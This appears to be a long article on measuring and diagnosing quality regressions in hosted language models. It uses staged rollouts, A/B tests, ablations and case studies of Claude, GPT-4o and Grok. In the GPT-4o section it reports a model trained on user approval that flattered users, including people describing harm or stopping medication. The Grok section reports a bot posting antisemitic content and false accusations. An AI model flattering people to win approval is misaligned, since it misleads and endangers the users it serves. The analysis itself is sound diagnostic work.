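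Stickiness also reduces the evidence in the data. In the middle row, the router makes only 5,000 choices, one per session, so the 45,000 requests contain about as much information about routing as 5,000 independent ones. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so treating every request as independent would make it a third of its correct size.

However, the clustering can help identify the cause. A sticky routing bug should spoil many answers in a row, and starting a new session may fix the problem. The compiler bug could spoil one answer but not the next. Putting each user's requests in order would therefore reveal a difference between two bugs with the same overall failure rate.

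### When request counts and user counts disagree

Google's engineers have found that comparing counts by request with counts by user can reveal problems that neither shows alone. Hauer and colleagues compared two measures of how well a service is working. The success ratio is the number of successful requests divided by all requests. To calculate their alternative, user-uptime, they classify the time between each user's requests as working or failing, then divide all users' total working time by their total active time. This keeps a few people who send huge numbers of requests from dominating the result.

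In one set of Google's data, 1% of users produced 62% of the events, so the success ratio mostly reflected their experience. In another case, a large customer with over 100,000 Gmail users had a much worse success ratio than other customers. The cause was a third-party app that a small number of its users had connected to their mailboxes. The app could not handle large mailboxes and kept retrying, which produced bursts of failed requests, although those users could still read their email. Request counts can also understate a failure, because users may give up when a service fails and send fewer requests than usual. Both could happen with a hosted model, because some people ask again several times after a bad answer and others close the window.

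Google Drive provides the most useful example for diagnosis. Both measures fell on day 4 of a 30-day period and did not fully recover until day 26, which looked like one long incident. When the engineers plotted the measures together, they saw the two lines separate on day 18. An attempted fix for the original problem had introduced a new problem, and users' software reacted differently to the new one. The engineers could then look for the new fault instead of asking why the old one had persisted.

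### Relative rates

The relative rate compares two groups directly:

relative rate = (failures in group A / total in group A) / (failures in group B / total in group B)

A ratio of 1 means the groups fail equally often. The training text *Measures of Risk* defines the risk ratio, or relative risk, of a disease in the same way. The routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, 20 times the initial share of 0.8%.

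Two rates being compared should use the same kind of case, unit and period. Dividing Anthropic's 16% by Bedrock's 0.18% gives a ratio of 89, but the 16% comes from one hour and Anthropic didn't say how long Bedrock's peak lasted. A peak measured over an hour tends to be higher than one measured over a day. A safer comparison is that even at its peak, Bedrock's share was less than a quarter of the 0.8% that Anthropic reported for the bug's early days. Such a gap between platforms is also evidence against faulty weights as the cause.

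The choice of unit can also hide a large difference. With 45 independent requests per user, a misrouting rate of 16% affects nearly every user and a rate of 0.8% affects 30%. The ratio between the two groups is 20 when we count requests but only 3.3 when we count users who were ever affected. The second ratio is smaller because the share of affected users can't exceed 100%, however many bad answers each user gets.

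### Why complaints make a poor numerator

Often the only failures anyone has counted are complaints. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that its database of side-effect reports can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs, because many cases are never reported, some are reported twice, and a report doesn't prove that the drug was responsible. Publicity also affects how many people report. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* adds that common products may have more reports simply because more people use them.

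Complaints about a model have all of these defects. Heavy users are the most likely to hit a rare fault, as the formula shows, and they probably also care most about quality and know where to complain. By late August 2025, developers were posting examples of Claude's poor work on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some speculated that Anthropic was limiting the model or had secretly replaced it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Such posts can bring in more complaints. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, said the service had also had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August, as InfoQ reported. Those problems could have left users in a worse mood even when the answers were sound.

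Complaint totals can be misleading. Suppose a product has 100,000 users and a bug affects 3,000 of them. One in 100 affected users complains about quality, and so does one in 1,000 of the rest, because every model makes mistakes. The company receives 30 complaints from affected users and 97 from unaffected ones, so about three quarters of the complaints are unrelated to the bug. If a news story then makes everyone twice as likely to complain, the total doubles even though the number of failures hasn't changed.

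Companies are used to complaints that a model has got worse. In April 2024, when people said that Claude 3 had deteriorated since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file had never changed and that every server ran the same software (quoted in Willison 2024, *15th April 2024*). Willison noted in August 2025 that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. This time they were justified, but the model file could still have been unchanged, because all three bugs were elsewhere in the system.

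The content of complaints is more useful than their number. Anthropic credited detailed reports from users with helping it identify and isolate the bugs. After finding the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5, it noticed that complaints about Opus 3 matched the same fault, and it rolled back the change there too. To estimate how often a fault occurs, a company has to check a random sample of all requests, including those nobody complained about.

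### Why Anthropic took weeks

Anthropic deployed its first fix for the routing bug on September 4, a month after the bug appeared. The early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and the company began to investigate only when the reports became more frequent and persistent in late August. By then the other bugs were appearing. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like a random decline with no single cause. When complaints surged on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. It had no clear way to match reports with recent changes, whereas OpenAI later traced feedback about Codex to the hardware it ran on.

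Anthropic's own tests also missed the decline. The company relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small "canary" groups first. It said the tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Most benchmarks would have been too small to detect the bug at its low initial rate anyway. Suppose a model passes 70% of a benchmark's tasks, each task takes one request, and every misrouted request gets a wrong answer. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only 0.56 percentage points. With 500 tasks, chance typically moves the score by about 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would have needed about 105,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. At the 16% rate, the score would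 fall by about 11 points, and 500 tasks would probably be enough, but only if the test requests went through the same routers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This made it harder to find examples and reproduce the bugs. The conversations engineers could most easily read therefore came from people who had chosen to report a problem.

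For some faults, a program can count the affected responses without anyone reading the conversations. After the corruption bug, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Stray Thai in English answers should be so rare that even a few cases in a large sample would be a warning. Such a test wouldn't have caught the routing bug, which made answers worse without leaving such an obvious sign.

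## Comparing cohorts during a staged rollout or A/B test

Every version of a model makes mistakes, so a failure rate alone doesn't show what an update did. The investigator must also estimate how often the same users would have encountered failures without the update, based on other users or on the same users on other days. This estimate is most reliable when the company picked the comparison group at random, less reliable when the group consists of users who haven't received the update yet, and least reliable when everyone got the update at once.

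### Randomized cohorts

Suppose a company gives a new version to 10,000 random users, keeps another 10,000 on the old version, and checks one conversation from each person. It finds 300 failures with the new version and 200 with the old one, or 3% against 2%. With groups this large, chance typically moves the difference by about 0.2 percentage points, so a one-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. A school holiday or a critical news story would have affected both groups alike, so it needs no correction.

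The company has to keep counting everyone it assigned to the new version, including people who switched back, and record how many stopped using the product altogether. Otherwise the users with the most failures drop out of the new version's figures, which makes that version look better than it is.

### Users who are still waiting

In a staged rollout, people who haven't received the update yet can serve as the control group. If the company picks each wave of users at random, this is nearly as good as an A/B test. If the update causes the failures, they should start in each wave when it gets the update, whereas an outside event would raise the failure rate in all waves on the same day.

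Many rollouts start with staff, volunteers or one subscription plan instead, and these groups often had a different failure rate to begin with. Difference-in-differences allows for this by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = (early group after − early group before) − (waiting group after − waiting group before)

In this invented example, volunteers get an update first:

| Group | Failure rate, week before | Failure rate, week after | Change |
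|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with the update | 4% | 7% | +3 points |
| Users still waiting | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

The volunteers got worse by 3 points and users without the update got worse by 1, so the estimated effect of the update is 3 − 1 = 2 points. Comparing the two groups in the second week alone would give 4 points, but the groups already differed by 2 before the update. Comparing the volunteers only with their own past would give 3 points, which includes the 1-point decline also seen in users without the update.

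The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update, the average failure rates of both groups would have changed by the same amount. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) adds a second assumption, that the update has no effect before it arrives. Volunteers who know that a better model is coming might save their hardest tasks for it. Their failure rate in the week before the update would then be unusually low, and the update would look worse than it is.

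Early adopters can easily break the parallel-trends assumption. Suppose a university term started in the second week, and harder work raised everyone's failure rate by half. The waiting users' rate rose from 2% to 3%. The volunteers already gave the model harder tasks, so their rate would have risen from 4% to 6% even without the update. The update's true effect is then 1 point, but the formula gives 2 points.

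Investigators often check whether the groups moved together in earlier weeks. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have little power to detect a real divergence, so passing one is weak evidence that the groups would have kept moving together without the update. They also describe methods that allow for this assumption being wrong by a limited amount. Suppose the gap between volunteers and waiting users never changed by more than half a point from week to week before the update, and the investigator assumes it would have changed by no more than that afterwards without the update. The effect then lies between 1.5 and 2.5 points, before allowing for chance.

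Users who already have an update are a poor control group for users who are just getting it. Suppose a fault gets worse with use. The first wave's failure rate rises from 2% to 4% in the week it gets the update, and to 7% a week later. The second wave gets the update in that later week, and its failure rate rises from 2% to 4%. An analyst who subtracts the first wave's change that week from the second's gets 2 − 3 = −1 percentage point and concludes that the update prevented failures, although it increased them in both waves. Roth and colleagues note that a standard regression method implicitly includes comparisons of this kind, and can produce an estimate with the opposite sign to every individual effect. Comparing each wave only with users who don't have the update yet avoids this problem.

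If the company turned on the update for whole organizations, the margin of error depends mostly on the number of organizations in each group, for the same reason that sticky routing makes a count of requests weaker evidence.

### Spillover between cohorts

All these comparisons assume that one user's version doesn't affect another user's results. With hosted models, this assumption can fail when colleagues with different versions edit the same code, when a bot's public replies reach people in both groups, or when both versions share servers.

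Suppose a new version writes longer answers. When 1% of users have it, it fails 5% of the time and the old version fails 2% of the time. When half of users have it, the long answers overload the servers that both versions share, and the failure rates rise to 6% and 4%. The measured difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2, even though the new version is now doing more harm, including to users who never got it.

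A staged rollout can reveal spillover between the groups. As the share of users with the update grows, the difference between the groups should stay about the same if there is no spillover. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows a LinkedIn marketplace test in which the difference kept falling. In a marketplace, a tool that helps one seller compete is less useful once its rivals have it too. With a feature that encourages comments, the difference can grow instead, because people comment more when their friends do.

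A changing difference could also be due to chance or an unusual week, so Han and colleagues developed a formal test. It checks whether users whose own version stayed the same between two stages had larger changes in their results when more of their friends or competitors got the update. It then randomly shuffles the other users' assignments many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a strong relationship. LinkedIn screens all its marketplace experiments this way. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) also uses the successive stages to choose between models of how the spillover works, though it tests its selection method on simulated data.

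When spillover comes from shared servers, a simpler remedy is to give each version its own servers during the test. The company then has to make sure that the two sets of machines are equivalent, because differences between them could confound the comparison.

### Changes released together

Random assignment can't separate the effects of changes that ship together, as in the GitHub Copilot test, no matter how many users take part. If a new version has new weights and a new system prompt, the company can give each change its own flag and salt. Users are then randomly assigned to all four combinations of old and new weights and prompts, so the rollout becomes a live version of the two-by-two swap test.

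Changes to training are harder to separate, because no flag can turn one off in a trained model. A company would have to train eight models to test every combination of three training changes. Testing each change alone takes four models, including the baseline, but cannot detect harm that occurs only when changes are combined.

### Before and after a full release

Once everyone has the update, the company can compare the failure rate only with the rate before the release, unless it kept a holdout group. Without one, anything else that changed at about the same time could also explain a rise in failures. The evidence against the update is stronger if the failure rate had been flat for months and jumped within an hour of the release than if it drifted upwards over several weeks.

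If failures start around the time of a release and stop around the time of its rollback, an unrelated cause is less likely than if only the start matched. But companies usually roll back when complaints are at their peak, and complaints tend to fall from a peak even without a fix. Announcing a fix can also make people stop complaining, so the investigator again needs failure rates from random samples of conversations, not complaint counts. If the company restores the old version to random groups of users in turn, those still waiting for it again provide a control group.

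### What a small test can miss

Small tests are bad at detecting rare failures. As with misrouted requests, the probability that n independent trials all escape a failure of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

Drug researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a study has had a particular side effect. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero.

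A low failure rate may still produce many failures in practice. The expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. A failure that happens once in 10,000 requests would occur about 100 times a day, yet a test of 1,000 requests would miss it about 90% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test with too few requests can miss failures even when those requests are just like real ones.

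Some harmful outputs are much rarer still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, ruling out such rates would take between 300,000 and 3 billion trials without a failure, so researchers look for ways to estimate them indirectly.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of 1,000 test users have very long conversations, seeing no failures among them puts an upper limit of about 5% on that group's failure rate. Clustering also weakens the result. If 1,000 conversations come from 100 people who each always or never trigger the fault, the effective sample size is 100 and the limit rises to 3%.

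Most failures also occur under the old version, so the company has to detect an increase, which takes more data. It would need about 23,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects before accepting a report that there were none. Thoroughness matters however large the sample is, because a failure that nobody counts will go undetected.

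### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a problem that an A/B test failed to catch. For each major update after the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI typically tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

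The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and the company then tried these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

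OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, also looked good. The doubts came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Employees were more specific, telling the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the favorable numbers and went ahead with the release.

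The two-day rollout began on April 24, and users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that others received praise after saying they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to return to GG, the version from late March, and it changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap.

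### Why the A/B test favored the faulty version

The problem was in what OpenAI measured. Neither account suggests a problem with how it assigned users to versions. The measures were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training, so the test partly repeated the training objective. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people would do well in such a test because of that fault. Picking the most popular of several candidates made that outcome more likely.

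Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, demonstrated the effect in randomized experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as justified or as unjustified. People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. A company that measured only the ratings and the intention to return would have chosen the sycophantic model. The gap might be smaller against a balanced model, because the comparison model in this experiment was instructed to disagree.

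A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice. Measuring sycophancy directly could have revealed the problem even in a small test. For example, if the share of flattering answers had doubled from 10% to 20%, grading about 200 answers from each group would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

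Commenting on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. A few people's sense that something is off is weak evidence for blocking a release, but it is a good basis for choosing what to measure next. OpenAI later measured sycophancy in GPT-5 by grading a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

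A small test would have missed some harms even with the right measure. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was similar in April, a test on 1,000 random users would have had about a 50% chance of including no such users. Such harm may also take weeks to develop. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

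### What the prompt fix and the rollback proved

The first explanation to circulate was wrong. After the Sunday fix, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and had found an antidote. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the system prompts from before and after the fix. The old prompt included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that comparing the prompts was a way to identify changes that could have caused the behavior. But Willison (2025) noted in an update to an April 29 post that OpenAI later confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

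An instruction to avoid flattery can reduce flattery whatever its cause, so the new prompt's success was weak evidence that the old prompt was to blame. The date the phrase was added was better evidence. If the phrase was in the prompt before April 24, it could not by itself explain a sudden change on that date, though it might have made the new weights' behavior worse.

If those observers were right and the prompt stayed the same on April 24, ChatGPT's users went through all four combinations of weights and prompt within about a week:

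| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt | Reported behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | GG | Old | Already too sycophantic, in the later view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| April 25 to 27 | HH | Old | Immediate complaints of absurd flattery |
| Late April 27 until the rollback | HH | New | Better, according to McLaughlin |
| After the rollback | GG | Adjusted | "More balanced" according to OpenAI, still sycophantic according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

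This resembles a swap test, but OpenAI published no failure rates for any of the four, and each came at a different time, with a lot of publicity in between. The step from the first row to the second is the most informative, because the complaints began when the weights changed. The last row is a weaker comparison because OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in production, so users did not return to exactly the system they had on April 23.

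The timing of the release and the rollback is good evidence that HH's weights were worse than GG's, but not that GG was sound. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those included GG. OpenAI still kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

The rollback also can't identify which training change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI is more tentative in its own account, saying that each change may have played a part, that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

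The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make the feedback explanation plausible, since people rate flattery highly. But a rollback to GG would have reduced the flattery just as much if another change, or a combination of changes, had caused it. The earlier separate tests don't identify the cause either. If they too lacked a measure of sycophancy, a change that looked beneficial could have been making the model more sycophantic. To test its suspicion directly, OpenAI would have to retrain HH without the thumbs reward, leave everything else the same, and compare how often the two versions flatter people when answering the same questions.

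## Comparing products built on the same model

Retraining a model to test one suspected cause is slow and expensive. A company that uses the same weights in several products can compare those products instead. If a failure appears in a coding tool but not in the API, the shared weights can't explain the difference by themselves, so the investigator can focus on what the coding tool adds. This reasoning fails if the two products actually use different weights, or if API users never do what triggers the failure.

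### What has to match

The comparison only works if the products use the same checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A shared model name doesn't guarantee this, and a single product can use several models. Claude Code, for example, uses Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, for some subtasks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users on Reddit said this happened more often than they expected, and that they could see it only in the detailed logs. Someone who compares Claude Code with Opus in the API may therefore be comparing several models with one.

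| What to match | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One product has newer weights, or passes part of the work to a smaller model |
| System prompt | Different instructions look like different ability |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | The product that allows less reasoning makes more mistakes with the same weights |
| Tools | A broken search or file edit looks like the model's mistake |
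| Conversation length | Some faults appear only in long or resumed sessions |
| Kind of task | Harder work produces more failures in any product |

The factors in the last two rows cause the most trouble because users, not the company, control them. Suppose that in both a chat app and a coding tool, 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones fail. If 10% of the app's conversations are long and 70% of the tool's are, the overall failure rates are 1.9% and 7.3%. The tool's rate is almost four times as high, even though the two products are equally reliable at any given length. Comparing the products separately on short and long conversations removes this misleading difference.

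Two products that matched in every row would fail equally often, so an investigator wants them to differ in one row at a time. One way to do this is to replay a failed request. Engineers record everything the harness sent to the model, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and the settings, then send it directly through the API many times. If the request fails as often as it did in the product, they change one part at a time, such as the prompt or the effort level, until the failure rate falls. If it works normally, the fault probably lies in how the product handles the answer or in the servers that receive its requests.

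Claude Code suits this method because it sends its own requests to Anthropic's API, and it sets the effort level sent with each conversation. When Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the API was unaffected, this meant that the API was handling requests correctly, including flawed ones. Any customer whose own software had sent the same flawed requests would presumably have got the same poor answers.

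### Three faults in Claude Code

All three changes behind the spring 2026 complaints had reasonable purposes. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort than at high effort, but much faster on most tasks.

The March 26 change was meant to save users money. Anthropic caches the processed text of an active session, which makes each new message cheaper. A session drops out of the cache after an hour's break, so the engineers decided to clear its old reasoning once at that point to send less text. By mistake, the harness kept clearing reasoning on every turn after that. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn and kept working with less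 and less record of why it had started.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the prompt because the new Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

The next table shows which Claude Code sessions each fault could reach. For API customers, every cell would read "normal".

| Dates in 2026 | Models | Default effort, no long break | Default effort, resumed after an hour | High effort, no long break | High effort, resumed after an hour |
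|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning | Less reasoning | Normal | Normal |
| March 26–April 6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning | Less reasoning, and earlier reasoning lost | Normal | Earlier reasoning lost |
| April 7–9 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Normal | Earlier reasoning lost | Normal | Earlier reasoning lost |
| April 10–15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
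| April 16–19 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Length limit | Length limit | Length limit | Length limit |
| From April 20 | All three | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The table is tidier than reality, since people who hadn't installed the fixed version kept the idle-session bug after April 10.

This pattern could look like a single vague decline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of sessions normally go badly, 80% use the default effort, and 30% are resumed after an hour's break. Suppose also that medium effort adds 2 percentage points to a session's chance of going badly, lost reasoning adds 10 and the length limit adds 3. The overall share of sessions that go badly then rises to 11.6% on March 4 and 14.6% on March 26, falls to 13% on April 7 and 10% on April 10, and returns to 13% on April 16.

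Averaged by week, starting on Monday, March 9, the same figures are 11.6%, 11.6%, 13.3%, 14.6%, 11.9% and 11.7%. The weekly averages hide the six good days in April because each of the two weeks they fall in also contains bad days. An engineer would see a mild decline that got worse in late March and never fully reversed.

Separating resumed sessions from the rest makes the second fault obvious. Between March 26 and April 6, resumed sessions would fail 21.6% of the time, while the others would stay at 11.6%. But an investigator would need a reason to suspect long breaks before making that split.

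Some users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and others that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Separately, people reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the idle-session bug caused this, because each time the harness deleted reasoning, the text no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to process it again. Lower reasoning effort should have made people reach their limits later, since the model writes less. Complaints about usage limits were therefore better evidence for the idle-session bug than complaints about quality, which all three faults could produce. InfoQ noted that a user's analysis of thousands of session logs also described symptoms close to those of the three faults.

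The third fault, a new line in the prompt, arrived with Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched to that model in Claude Code on April 16 got the new weights and the new line at once, and could easily have blamed the weights. Users who stayed with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got only the line, so if their sessions also got worse that day, Opus 4.7's weights couldn't be the reason. People using Opus 4.7 through the API got the new weights without the line, but they were a useful comparison only if they were doing similar coding work.

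### Why Anthropic's staff didn't see the bug

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems, although employees use it heavily enough that their experience should have been a good check on complaints. Anthropic attributes the failure to reproduce the idle-session bug to two unrelated experiments.

One experiment, which ran only for employees, tested how the servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, and it happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. So engineers who suspected the first experiment and installed a customer build could still fail to see the bug. Anthropic hasn't explained how either experiment interfered with attempts to reproduce it.

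A test that can't trigger a fault gives no evidence about whether customers have it. Success in 1,000 staff sessions would be just as likely with the bug as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rule of three doesn't apply. To reproduce this fault, an engineer needed the customers' exact setup and a session left idle for over an hour, then continued for several turns, so a routine ten-minute test in a new session could not find it. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and automated tests of the whole product, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

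The display experiment may also have made the customers' complaints more confusing. Anthropic doesn't say whether it ran the experiment on customers too. If it did so for some of them, the bug wouldn't have affected most of their command-line sessions, and two people who left their sessions idle for the same time could have had different results. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

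### Confirming a prompt fault by ablation

By comparing products, Anthropic could narrow the cause to Claude Code's harness or prompt, but not to one line of the prompt. Its engineers identified the line with ablations, which linked the length limit to the 3% drop. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be chance than a single bad result among many tests.

The 25-word limit could plausibly cause this harm because a model can use the text between tool calls to work out what it has learned and what to do next, and the limit leaves little room for that. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame for the complaints. The ablation supports this for the last of the three faults, since restoring the old prompt was enough to remove the measured harm.

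Removing one line at a time can give the wrong answer when lines affect each other. The table below shows invented failure rates for a prompt with two suspicious lines, A and B.

| Lines in the prompt | If either line is enough | If both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 10% | 1% |
| B only | 10% | 1% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

In the middle column, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tried only single removals would conclude that neither line was responsible. In the right-hand column, removing either line fixes the problem, so each looks like the whole cause. Testing all four combinations distinguishes the two cases. With more lines, it helps both to remove each line from the full prompt and to add each line to a prompt that works.

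A successful workaround is weaker evidence than an ablation. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who said the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and who wrote a script to counteract five of the model's bad habits. InfoQ took the improvement that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script addressed several habits at once and, like OpenAI's instruction against flattery, might have helped whatever the cause.

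### Grok's posts on X in July 2025

xAI offers its Grok models in an app, through an API, and as a bot on X that replies in public when someone types @grok in a post. On July 8, 2025 the bot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a video game. In one widely viewed thread it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account, and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's floods in Texas. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021. The tagged account seemed to have nothing to do with the woman.

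xAI explained itself late that Friday, in a statement that the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot had accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions to what the model received. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM the next day, 16 hours later. The company called the update "independent of the underlying language model" and reported that no other service using a Grok model had been affected.

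xAI ran ablations and blamed three of the 11 obsolete instructions: that the bot tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led the model to put engagement above its values and to reinforce any hatred already in a thread. xAI did not blame the instruction to mention any news or world event related to a post, but that instruction might have encouraged the false link to the Texas floods.

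Eleven lines allow 2,048 combinations, and xAI didn't say which ones it tried or how often each failed. It said that after deleting the whole set, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. This holds the provocation constant, but it isn't convincing without a baseline. Suppose a certain kind of thread draws an offensive reply 20% of the time, and engineers collect only the threads where that happened. If they rerun each one, about 80% will get an acceptable reply even with nothing fixed. To show that the deletion helped, they have to rerun the same threads many times with the obsolete lines still in place, and compare the failure rates with and without those lines.

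TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, "easily falsified". Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread with no earlier bigoted posts and kept it up while several users objected. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also describes Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

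Such examples are strong evidence against Musk's claim that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and against the idea that it only echoed other people's posts. They are weaker evidence against the rest of xAI's account, because the line about offending the politically correct doesn't depend on what others in the thread wrote and so could have affected those replies too.

### What the contrast with other Grok products supports

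xAI's claim that other services were unaffected has two possible meanings. It could mean that no other service ran the faulty code, which a company can check in its own records. It could also mean that no other service gave such answers, which would require a count of answers, and xAI published none. In the first sense, the claim is about exposure, and it is believable because the update was part of the bot's own code.

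Nobody appears to have published a test from July 8 that put the same threads to Grok's app or the API. A lack of complaints from those products would be weak evidence, because conversations in the app are private, while anyone on X could see the bot's replies and share the worst. The bot also answered in the middle of strangers' arguments. Once the first offensive posts had spread, more people were probably trying to provoke more of them, and xAI gave increasing abuse of the bot as its reason for switching it off. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. The trouble started within hours of the update, which favors the instructions, but prodding could still have made the number of offensive posts much larger.

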